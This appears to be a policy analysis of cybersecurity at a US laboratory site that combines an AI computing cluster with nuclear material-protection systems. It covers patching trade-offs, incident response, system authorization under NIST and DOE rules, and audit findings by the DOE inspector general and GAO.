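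Some intruders exploit an operating system flaw that gives an ordinary account administrator privileges. Staff can fix such a flaw by updating the nodes and restarting them. Updating a 500-node cluster 25 nodes at a time, at four hours per batch, takes 80 hours. The other 95 percent of the cluster keeps running during each batch, and staff can avoid interrupting jobs by waiting for each node's work to finish before updating it.

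Patching clusters through a rolling restart can take days. On June 11, 2026, the Ohio Supercomputer Center began a rolling restart of its clusters to fix a Linux flaw, starting with the login computers. Six days later, 29 nodes still had to be restarted, according to the center's *Rolling Reboot for Security Fix* (2026).

Patching half the nodes gives less than half the protection, because an intruder who runs a job on one unpatched node and gains administrator access there may be able to read everyone's files. Until every node is patched, the scheduler should at least keep new jobs from outside users off the unpatched ones.

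The alternative is to restart everything at once. Penn State did this on April 30, 2026, after finding its cluster vulnerable to a Linux flaw called Copy Fail, and the restart killed every running job (Penn State ICDS, *Security Advisory 2026-04-30*, 2026). The flaw affected Linux versions built since 2017, and working attack code was already public, according to *IMPORTANT Linux Kernel Copy Fail LPE Vulnerability* (2026), OSG's warning to members of a federation of research computing sites.

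These interruptions are becoming frequent. The University of Tartu in Estonia had to interrupt its computing services because of Linux flaws on April 30 and twice in July. The last outage lasted 23 and a half hours, according to UTHPC's *Newly Disclosed Linux kernel Security Incident*, and some older GPU nodes stayed isolated afterwards.

A temporary setting can block some flaws without a restart, but it may break other things. At Singapore's national supercomputing centre, one such setting disabled debugging tools and would have made some parallel jobs fail or hang if staff had not changed the defaults, according to NSCC Singapore's *[Advisory] MPI, Debugger and Profiler Behavior After CVE-2026-46333 Mitigation*.

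#### How fast attackers move

AI is finding flaws faster than most teams can fix them. Microsoft's monthly update in November 2026 fixed 1,235 flaws, up from 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). Researchers have published more than 100,000 flaws this year, over twice last year's total, and the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

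The PHP flaws show how little time defenders can have to react. Researchers at the security company Calif found them in August with help from an AI model. Details leaked in October, and PHP's developers rushed out a fix on October 21. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that Amazon's decoy servers had already recorded an attempt on October 17. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) reports that attackers were probing firewalls whose management pages ran PHP by October 23, and eventually took over 25 machines. At one organisation linked to the US government, they moved from the firewall to the internal network within hours. US federal agencies had until October 29 to patch.

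An 80-hour update that began when the PHP fix was released would have ended on October 24, a day after those attacks started. Computing nodes rarely run PHP, but user portals, monitoring pages and firewalls often do. These systems are few and quick to update. Webglobe patched the supported versions of PHP across 1,200 servers in about three hours.

Some experts consider the alarm over PHP overblown. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) reports millions of attack attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins three weeks after the fix. An attack that works on one server rarely works on another, because it depends on details of each installation. That obstacle may not last, since the security company Hacktron found that leading AI models adapted the attack to a new target in hours, although the open models it tested failed (*PHP2Shell & October’s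 critical CVEs, two weeks on*, 2026).

#### When the patch is the problem

Urgent patching can also break systems. On November 17, 2026, an internal classified network at the NSA went down. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed patches that followed the PHP alert and said some systems did "not come back up". Of the several large outages that week, only the NSA's has an official explanation that ties it directly to urgent patching. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) gives other causes for most of them. Microsoft's outage involved a defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. Observer reports that officials traced the air traffic outage to a router that a contractor had installed.

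For the example cluster, the choice between a rolling update and a full restart depends mostly on whether attackers already have working exploit code. Both methods take 2,000 node-hours out of service, worth $32,000. A full restart also loses the work jobs have done since they last saved, which averages half an hour, worth $4,000, if they save hourly.

A rolling update leaves the flaw open for up to 80 hours, during which the site would expect 0.055 account takeovers. If half of those led to a ten-day closure, like the one in Edinburgh in 2020, the expected loss would be about $53,000. That is far more than the $4,000 cost of restarting at once, so the site should do so when attack code is public. Otherwise, far fewer intruders could use the flaw, and a rolling update is probably better.

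A bad patch could still change this calculation, because a 5 percent chance of losing an extra day would add $9,600 to the expected cost of a rushed restart. Guo and colleagues note that a full-scale test system is usually impractical. The site could instead close logins immediately, update 25 nodes as a test, and restart the other 475 four hours later if they work.

Material-protection systems need a slower patching routine. They have no connection to the cluster or the internet, which makes a newly public flaw harder for attackers to reach. A failed patch could also leave guards unable to monitor the material. Staff should test each update on spare equipment and install it at a planned time, with extra guards on duty and material accountants ready to keep records on paper.

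### Who does what when the alarm is real

If the decoy login raises an alert at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, the duty security officer should be able to isolate the cluster without asking anyone, because delay helps the intruder and a mistaken stop costs only about $8,000 an hour. The officer should have no authority over the materials building, where the guards' commander and the safety manager make the decisions.

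Isolating the cluster means cutting its outside connections and halting new jobs while leaving the nodes switched on, because some evidence exists only in memory. According to SUSE, which makes a version of Linux, an attacker who uses Copy Fail can change the copy of a program in memory without changing the file on disk, so integrity checks find nothing and a restart erases the traces. An emergency restart to fix such a flaw can therefore destroy the proof that someone has already used it. Before restarting, staff should copy the memory of the login computers and any suspicious nodes.

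The table is one way to match the response to what staff have found.

| Finding | Cluster | Materials building | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary account taken over | Suspend the account; keep running | A line in the daily report | Tell the user's institution |
| An administrator's login, or many accounts at once | Isolate | Phone the guards and safety staff; check who can enter both buildings | Cut all logins and transfers |
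| Login of someone who also works with the materials, or a fault in a shared utility | Isolate | Suspend that person's badge and passwords; check seals, recent record changes and ventilation readings | Cut all logins and transfers |
| Any sign of tampering with material-protection systems | Isolate | Stop movements of material; switch to patrols and paper; count everything | Cut all access; call the regulator and the FBI |

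Staff should warn the guards by phone or radio, because the intruder may be reading email and a spam filter may block an emailed warning, as one did at Bath in 2020. The guards need to know whose badges to distrust and whether alarms, doors or power might malfunction, but they don't need technical details. Safety staff should read the ventilation gauges in person rather than rely on a remote display.

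After a break-in, staff need to count the materials if someone could have changed the records, or if a person with access to the materials may have helped the intruder. A break-in that stays on the cluster doesn't otherwise require a count. Counting 400 containers at 15 minutes each would take 100 hours of work. Checking a random quarter of them would miss a single false entry three times out of four, so a partial count can't rule one out. Accountants should check the containers against measurements and paper records, because the database may have been altered.

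#### Cutting off partners

Blocking a university's logins does not end sessions that are already open, and an intruder with a 12-hour certificate could copy up to 54 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Staff should first close the data-transfer nodes, then end open sessions, revoke certificates and agents' credentials, and finally block the university's login service.

The laboratory also has to warn its partners directly, since the intruder may have reached their systems too. Lee says most arrangements like the Genesis Mission still lack shared information about incidents and clear lines of responsibility. Each partnership agreement could name a contact who can be reached at night, specify who may cut the connection, and set a deadline for sending logs. OMB already requires federal agencies to give their logs to CISA and the FBI on request after a suspected break-in.

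#### Proving the data and models clean

Investigators first have to estimate when the intruder arrived, which may be long before the first alert. Law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *PHP2Shell* (2026) recommends keeping logs from August 1, the day PHP's developers received the first report of the flaws. A site that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the first seven weeks of those logs by the time the fix came out.

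Staff can rebuild the computing nodes from a trusted copy of their software and replace every password and key the intruder could have reached. The cluster's data are harder to restore because backing up everything is too expensive. Guo and colleagues suggest giving priority to backing up settings and critical project files, and getting new copies of the rest from the original owners.

Staff may not need to reload the four institutions' 500 terabytes. They can instead compute each file's fingerprint and compare it with the one its owner holds. Guo and colleagues consider regular checks of a whole file system infeasible, but the cluster is idle after an incident, so fifty nodes that each read a gigabyte a second would finish in under three hours. The comparison is unreliable if the only list of fingerprints was on the cluster, where the intruder could have changed it.

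Staff have no outside original to compare a model with, and testing can't rule out a hidden backdoor. Guo and Tomlinson recommend custody records that trace data from their arrival to their influence on a model's weights. With these records and separately stored fingerprints of every checkpoint, staff can return to the last checkpoint saved before the intruder arrived. If the intruder had access for 12 days and the training run uses 640 processors, repeating those days costs about $369,000. Keeping the later checkpoints would be cheaper, but nobody could be sure that the finished model was free of tampering. The laboratory might accept that risk for a model that will never run commands.

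Staff should restart the management zone first, then storage, then a few nodes, and let users back last, with new credentials. Someone who did not do the cleanup should check the evidence and approve each step, because people who have spent a week on the cleanup will want to finish.

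## Approving the system and auditing its protections

US federal rules require a named official to approve a computer system before it goes into use. The official reads the evidence about the system's weaknesses and accepts the remaining risk in a written authorization to operate. At a national laboratory, a contractor usually runs the cluster, but a federal employee must sign the authorization.

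### From a boundary to a signature

NIST's general method is the same for a payroll system and a supercomputer. Staff first draw a boundary around everything the approval will cover. At the example laboratory, they have to decide whether to include the data-transfer nodes and the cooling controls, because nobody will test what they leave out.

Staff then categorise the system by rating the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. The highest of the three ratings becomes the system's overall rating. The open cluster might rate moderate for stolen or altered data and low for an outage, which would make it a moderate system. The nuclear inventory is a high system because a false entry could hide missing material.

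The system's security category determines the starting list of controls, which are individual safeguards such as reviewing accounts or locking a server room. NIST's lists, called baselines, have 149 controls for low-impact systems, 287 for moderate-impact ones and 370 for high-impact ones. Staff adjust the list and write a security plan explaining how they meet each control. The cluster can inherit some controls, such as the fence and the guards, from the rest of the site.

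Assessors who did not build the system then test the controls. At three hours each, 288 controls would take four people more than five weeks to test. Staff list the weaknesses they have not fixed, with a person responsible and a deadline for each. The official then approves the system, approves it with conditions, or refuses.

Suppose the assessors find that an intruder on one node could read every project's files, and estimate a 3 percent chance a year that this leads to a ten-day closure. At $192,000 a day, the expected loss is $57,600 a year. The official could reasonably approve the cluster for a year on condition that staff restrict each group of nodes to its own folders before the year ends. This calculation doesn't work for the material-protection systems, because nobody can put a dollar value on missing plutonium. It also leaves out the four institutions that own the data, which would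 share the loss but do not sign the approval. Their agreements with the laboratory could require it to tell them which risks the official has accepted.

After approval, staff keep checking the controls and report important changes. DOE systems without continuous monitoring need a new authorization every three years. If the cluster's AI software changes every two weeks, it will go through about 78 updates in that time, so test results from the last authorization will be for a much older version of the software.

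*The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025), a report by the department's Office of Inspector General, describes failures at nearly every step during fiscal 2024.

| Step | What should happen | What the inspector general found at one or more sites |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the boundary | Staff list every component | Eight listed components were not physically there |
| Assess the risk | Staff estimate the likelihood and harm of each threat | One site had no risk assessment for any of the three systems reviewed |
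| Choose controls | Staff use NIST's current list | 82 of 101 systems at four sites used a list that NIST withdrew in 2021 |
| Test | Assessors check the controls | One site had tested 18 percent of the controls on a system in the high category |
| Accept the risk | An official signs | An official knew of weak password rules, but the site could not show a formal acceptance |
| Keep watching | Staff monitor the system and renew its approval | One system was running on an authorization from 2014 |

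If the system in the fourth row had the standard 370 controls, about 300 of them had not been tested. The site with the 2014 authorization started renewing it in fiscal 2017 but never finished, partly because it had decided to retire the system. A materials site could easily make the same mistake with an old inventory database that it keeps planning to replace.

### What the supercomputing overlay changes

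SP 800-234, NIST's supercomputing overlay, starts from the moderate baseline. The public draft by Guo and colleagues lists all 287 moderate controls and adds one, a limit on simultaneous sessions. Their final version tailors 60 controls, so nearly four-fifths of the 288 apply to a supercomputer exactly as they do to an office network.

The changes mostly adapt rules that would interrupt long jobs or slow the machine, such as automatic logouts and repeated virus scans. Some also reduce testing. Where nodes are identical, the draft says that scanning one may be enough, which at the example site would mean one scan instead of 500. An intruder might have changed just one node, so this is safe only if staff can show that the nodes are identical, for example by comparing fingerprints of their software. The draft also recommends assessors who know HPC systems.

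The draft did not change the controls on supply chains, incident response and staff screening. This is a significant gap for an AI cluster, where users bring in thousands of outside packages and an incident may involve dozens of institutions. Guo and colleagues also suggest that multi-tenant systems may need their own overlay. The example cluster is multi-tenant, so its official should treat SP 800-234 as a starting point.

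The moderate baseline is not enough for secret work. NIST defines moderate harm as "serious" and reserves the high category for "severe or catastrophic" harm, which better describes the loss of nuclear weapons information. NIST's standards also do not apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems expressly approve them. The Committee on National Security Systems, a group of US agencies, sets separate rules that rate confidentiality, integrity and availability separately and add requirements for classified information. The officials responsible for the example site's classified enclave could still use the overlay's advice about schedulers and diskless nodes, but they should use it in addition to the classified rules.

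### Which rules apply where

A mixed site has to follow several sets of rules. The table covers the United States, and some of its rows would never apply to the same site.

| Part of the site | Main rules | Who approves or inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Open cluster and restricted enclave | Federal information security law; DOE Order 205.1D on cybersecurity; NIST controls | A federal official at DOE |
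| Classified enclave or cloud | National security system rules; DOE and NNSA directives | A federal official at DOE or NNSA |
| Nuclear material-protection systems at a DOE site | DOE orders on accounting for nuclear material and on physical protection, with the cybersecurity order for the computers | DOE or NNSA |
| Commercial power reactor | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's cybersecurity rule | The commission |
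| Laboratory with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins | The select-agent regulations | The health or agriculture department |
| Outside partners in the Genesis Mission | Executive Order 14363, through agreements with DOE | DOE |
| Private data centre on leased land | The lease, and whatever its customers require | Mostly the company |

DOE's order on nuclear material accounting requires contractors to measure their material, keep records and investigate differences, with stricter rules for larger quantities and for material that is easier to misuse. It protects the cluster only indirectly, by making it harder to falsify the inventory without detection. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General, the cybersecurity order covers both sets of computers but lets the heads of DOE's offices adapt the controls. This discretion is sensible because a weapons plant and a physics laboratory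 face different threats, but a partner who uses three laboratories may have to follow three versions of the rules.

The reactor rule, from 2009, is more specific about harm. Operators must protect the computers involved in safety, security and emergency response, and the systems that support them, against cyberattacks up to the severity set by an official description of likely attackers. The rule would cover a shared cooling or power system if an attack on it could disable one of those functions. It does not cover research reactors or fuel factories, which have less detailed requirements. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to revise its regulations within 18 months, so operators should check the current text.

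The select-agent regulations require a security plan that covers information systems. Laboratories must control outside connections to the computers that manage security for the rooms holding the agents, limit each user's access, guard against malicious code, install updates, and have backup measures in case door or camera systems fail. These are good rules for material-protection systems. However, the regulations cover the pathogens and some of their genetic material but do not cover digital sequences stored on a cluster, such as the public health institute's virus genomes.

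The main US civilian programme that set security standards for high-risk chemical facilities, including one for cybersecurity, lapsed in July 2023 when Congress did not renew it.

The IAEA's graded levels could fill some of these gaps. NIST's moderate baseline lets a site connect systems if it controls and monitors the traffic, but the IAEA's strictest level allows only outward traffic. A US site can apply the outward-only rule voluntarily, and probably should for the computers it uses to guard and account for controlled materials.

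#### The security clauses of the Genesis order

Executive Order 14363 adds requirements for the platform that joins DOE's computers and data. DOE must run the platform under the applicable rules on classification, supply chains and federal cybersecurity. The plan for bringing in outside datasets must include "appropriate risk-based cybersecurity measures". DOE must also set "uniform and stringent" cybersecurity standards for collaborators outside the federal government and vet users to the highest standards.

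These clauses mostly point to existing rules. The order has no clause on material-protection systems, even though it covers production plants and national security sites. It encourages but does not require other agencies that contribute data to adopt risk-based security measures, though federal information security law still applies to them. DOE's annual report to the president must cover six subjects, including users, partnerships and scientific results, but security is not one of them. DOE could therefore meet the reporting requirement without disclosing any failed security tests.

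### Who is answerable at the seams

The hardest cases are those where two systems are connected by something that neither official's approval covers. At the example site, one official approves the cluster and another approves the material-protection systems, but the chilled-water plant belongs to the facilities department. If an intruder on the cluster could disturb the materials building through that plant, both approvals might be correct and still miss the problem.

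The inspector general found routine security lapses in fiscal 2024. At one location, workstations went without updates because neither of two organisations thought it was responsible for fixing known flaws. At another, 13 of 25 sampled administrators had missed their yearly specialist training but still had working accounts. One site said such lapses occurred because its cybersecurity team had no authority to disable accounts.

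The same problem occurs higher up. The DOE Office of Inspector General reported in December 2025 that some sites took cybersecurity direction from the local federal office that oversees them rather than from DOE's chief information officer. Some resisted the chief information officer's requests as "unfunded mandates". Their objection has some merit, because new requirements often came with little or no money. But a Genesis user can work across several sites in one job, and a fix at one site does not protect the others.

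A university or software company outside the government has to follow the Department of Energy's (DOE) rules mainly because it signed an agreement. DOE spends more than 90 percent of its budget through contracts, so outdated terms matter. *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026), an audit by the accounting firm KPMG for the DOE Office of Inspector General, found such terms for contractors and subcontractors.

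If the data centre planned for a private tenant at Savannah River eventually gets its own reactor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or DOE would have to approve the reactor, depending on who owns it and what it is for. That approval would not cover the data centre's computers.

The example site could deal with most of this using a one-page list of everything that the cluster and the materials building share, including people, power, water, vendors and doors, with one person named as responsible for each item. Both approving officials would sign the list and review it whenever someone adds a connection. If an item has no name next to it, neither official should approve the systems it connects.

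### What the inspector general's audits show

Federal law requires the inspector general to evaluate DOE's unclassified cybersecurity every year. For fiscal 2024, auditors tested controls, scanned for known flaws and checked earlier repairs at 29 locations. KPMG also rated six of these locations on 37 measures, using a scale from 1 ("ad-hoc") to 5 ("optimized"). The White House budget office counts level 4 and above as effective.

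In fiscal 2024, DOE closed 19 of the 63 recommendations still open from earlier years, or 30 percent. The inspector general made 79 new ones, and 120 were open at the end of the year. The closure rate was 77 percent in fiscal 2021, 38 percent in 2022 and 62 percent in 2023, so the 2024 rate was the lowest of the four years. It was low partly because three sites had not finished their repairs and asked auditors not to retest their findings.

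At one site, auditors checking on an earlier finding identified 660 flaws of medium or greater severity from missing updates, on 17 of the 18 servers they tested. A year earlier, they had found more than 510 on 10 of 15. The average per tested server barely changed, from about 34 to 37. The site had not improved after the warning, and the flaws now affected nearly every server tested.

The six rated sites did much better on logins than on most other measures.

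| Measure | Sites rated effective, out of six |
|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant second factor for administrators | 5 |
| Phishing-resistant second factor for other users | 4 |
| Accurate list of information systems | 4 |
| Checking suppliers' products and services | 3 |
| Finding and fixing software flaws | 2 |
| Reviewing administrators' accounts and permissions | 0 |
| Preventing data theft | 0 |
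| Assessing, authorizing and monitoring systems | 0 |

Across all 37 measures, 52 of the 222 ratings (23 percent) reached level 4. The strong login results are encouraging for a cluster where stolen accounts are the most common threat. The zeros are more worrying for a materials site because they concern what happens after an intruder gets in and whether anyone has properly assessed the risk.

The other three sites were at the lowest level on the suppliers measure, and some sites said they had been relying on the department's supply-chain programme. Yet the inspector general's count of recommendations by subject shows none for supply chains from 2022 to 2024. A laboratory could therefore have no open supply-chain recommendations and still have weak supply-chain security.

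#### Later results, with less detail

*Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026), also from the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, reports 33 findings and 73 recommendations for fiscal 2025. Thirteen of the findings were repeated from the year before. Managers at two locations disagreed with nine of the recommendations. The drop from 79 new recommendations does not necessarily show improvement, because the two figures count different things. The status of each finding is controlled information, so the public cannot calculate a closure rate for 2025.

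The governance audit, published on May 28, 2026, found that DOE had not fully built a department-wide inventory of information systems. Four of six sites had good lists of their own, but nobody had combined the sites' lists into a complete one. DOE also had not fully set up a programme to monitor risk across the department or checked whether the data its offices reported were complete and accurate. DOE accepted all 11 of KPMG's recommendations. Until DOE finishes the inventory, staff who discover a bad software package at one laboratory will have to ask the others whether they use it.

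#### What the sample cannot show

These audits covered only unclassified systems, so they provide no evidence about the classified enclave. The public versions do not show whether any AI cluster or material-protection system was tested. The inspector general chose systems by judgement and warns that the weaknesses may not represent DOE as a whole. Auditors who return to sites with past problems will find more problems than a random sample would.

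The audits also do not measure intrusions. Auditors found flaws that an attacker could have used but did not determine whether anyone had used each one. DOE has a separate office for cyber assessments, but its detailed results are not generally public. The audits show that several DOE sites have failed at basic maintenance and authorization, but estimating the chance that an intruder could reach controlled materials would take different evidence.

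### GAO's review of the weapons agency

In *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined whether NNSA and its seven site contractors followed six basic practices, including assigning responsibility, assessing risk across the organisation and monitoring it continuously. GAO relied on documents and interviews and did not scan machines.

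| Environment | Practices in place in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary IT, including systems for weapons design | NNSA had fully adopted four of six; its contractors had fully adopted three |
| Operational technology, such as manufacturing equipment and building controls | NNSA had fully adopted none |
| IT inside nuclear weapons or in contact with them | NNSA had adopted most or was acting on them, but had no strategy for the specific risks |

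The middle row, on operational technology, matters most here because that technology includes the ventilation, power and doors that a cluster might share with a materials building. Three of the seven contractors also did not believe their contracts required them to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity. GAO made nine recommendations, and NNSA agreed with all of them.

GAO reported that, as of May 2023, NNSA had not fully carried out any of GAO's nine recommendations. In September 2024, NNSA issued a new cybersecurity directive that extends to operational technology and weapons IT, and told contractors that they must monitor their subcontractors. By late 2025, GAO had marked all nine recommendations as implemented.

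An agency can implement a recommendation without fixing the weakness behind it. GAO had asked NNSA to identify the resources it needed for operational technology, and NNSA met that request with a business case in February 2024 and a monitoring project in its budget process. NNSA has estimated that it could have hundreds of thousands of operational technology systems, and in 2023 GAO found that it was still taking early steps towards an inventory. If there are 200,000 systems and each takes an hour to assess, the work would occupy about 110 people for a year. There is no public information on how much of the work NNSA has finished.

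The ninth recommendation called for language requiring third-party validation of contractors' and subcontractors' security measures. GAO's explanation for closing the recommendation describes a monitoring programme that NNSA officials approve, but does not mention a third party. A site that relies on a subcontractor for its badge readers or chillers should therefore ask who last tested them.

### Is security keeping pace with the Genesis Mission?

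In June 2026 Lee argued that the mission is growing faster than the security design meant to protect it. Lee wrote SP 800-234 with 16 others and also works for a contractor, ShorePoint, so Lee's expertise and financial interest both deserve some weight.

Lee argues that federal supercomputers developed as isolated machines with a few vetted users, so their operators could reasonably put speed ahead of security. The mission connects them to commercial clouds, companies, many more researchers and autonomous agents all at once. Lee considers shared logins across institutions an almost entirely unsolved problem in federal supercomputing, and says NIST's general controls are a necessary foundation but the guidance on applying them has not caught up with very large AI workloads.

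Lee recommends basing assessments on each machine's actual risks instead of generic compliance checklists, and involving security staff in designing the platform as well as reviewing it afterwards. Lee would also fund the informal meetings where security engineers from different laboratories compare notes, and considers them currently more valuable than any formal policy document, even though Lee had just helped to write one. The article does not mention SP 800-234, which had come out a month earlier.

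The description of isolated machines fits the weapons laboratories better than DOE's open science centres, which have served thousands of outside users for years. The rapid growth is harder to dispute. According to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), the mission had 297 projects across 369 institutions by October 2026, and DOE had brought its Lux supercomputer online in less than a year. The inspector general's work supports Lee's general concern, but it also suggests that the basics need attention first, since finding missing updates on 17 of 18 servers required no specialised assessment.

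DOE does not appear to have answered Lee directly. Its closest public response came months earlier from Darío Gil, who runs the mission. In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, he said that teams had been testing the platform with simulated AI attacks "from day one" and then improving its defences. According to MeriTalk, he has also told lawmakers that access to a model will depend on its training data, and that DOE will not export models containing classified information to private companies.

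Testing with simulated attacks is the kind of realistic assessment Lee wants, and AI attackers are a sensible choice because they are improving quickly. But Gil gave no results, and such tests might not cover the computers of 369 institutions. DOE does not appear to have published its plan for securing outside datasets, which was due in late March 2026. Each year, DOE could publish how many simulated attacks crossed from one site to another and how many of the weaknesses they exposed remain unfixed. The inspector general's 2024 report shows that DOE can release such numbers without naming a site or describing a flaw.
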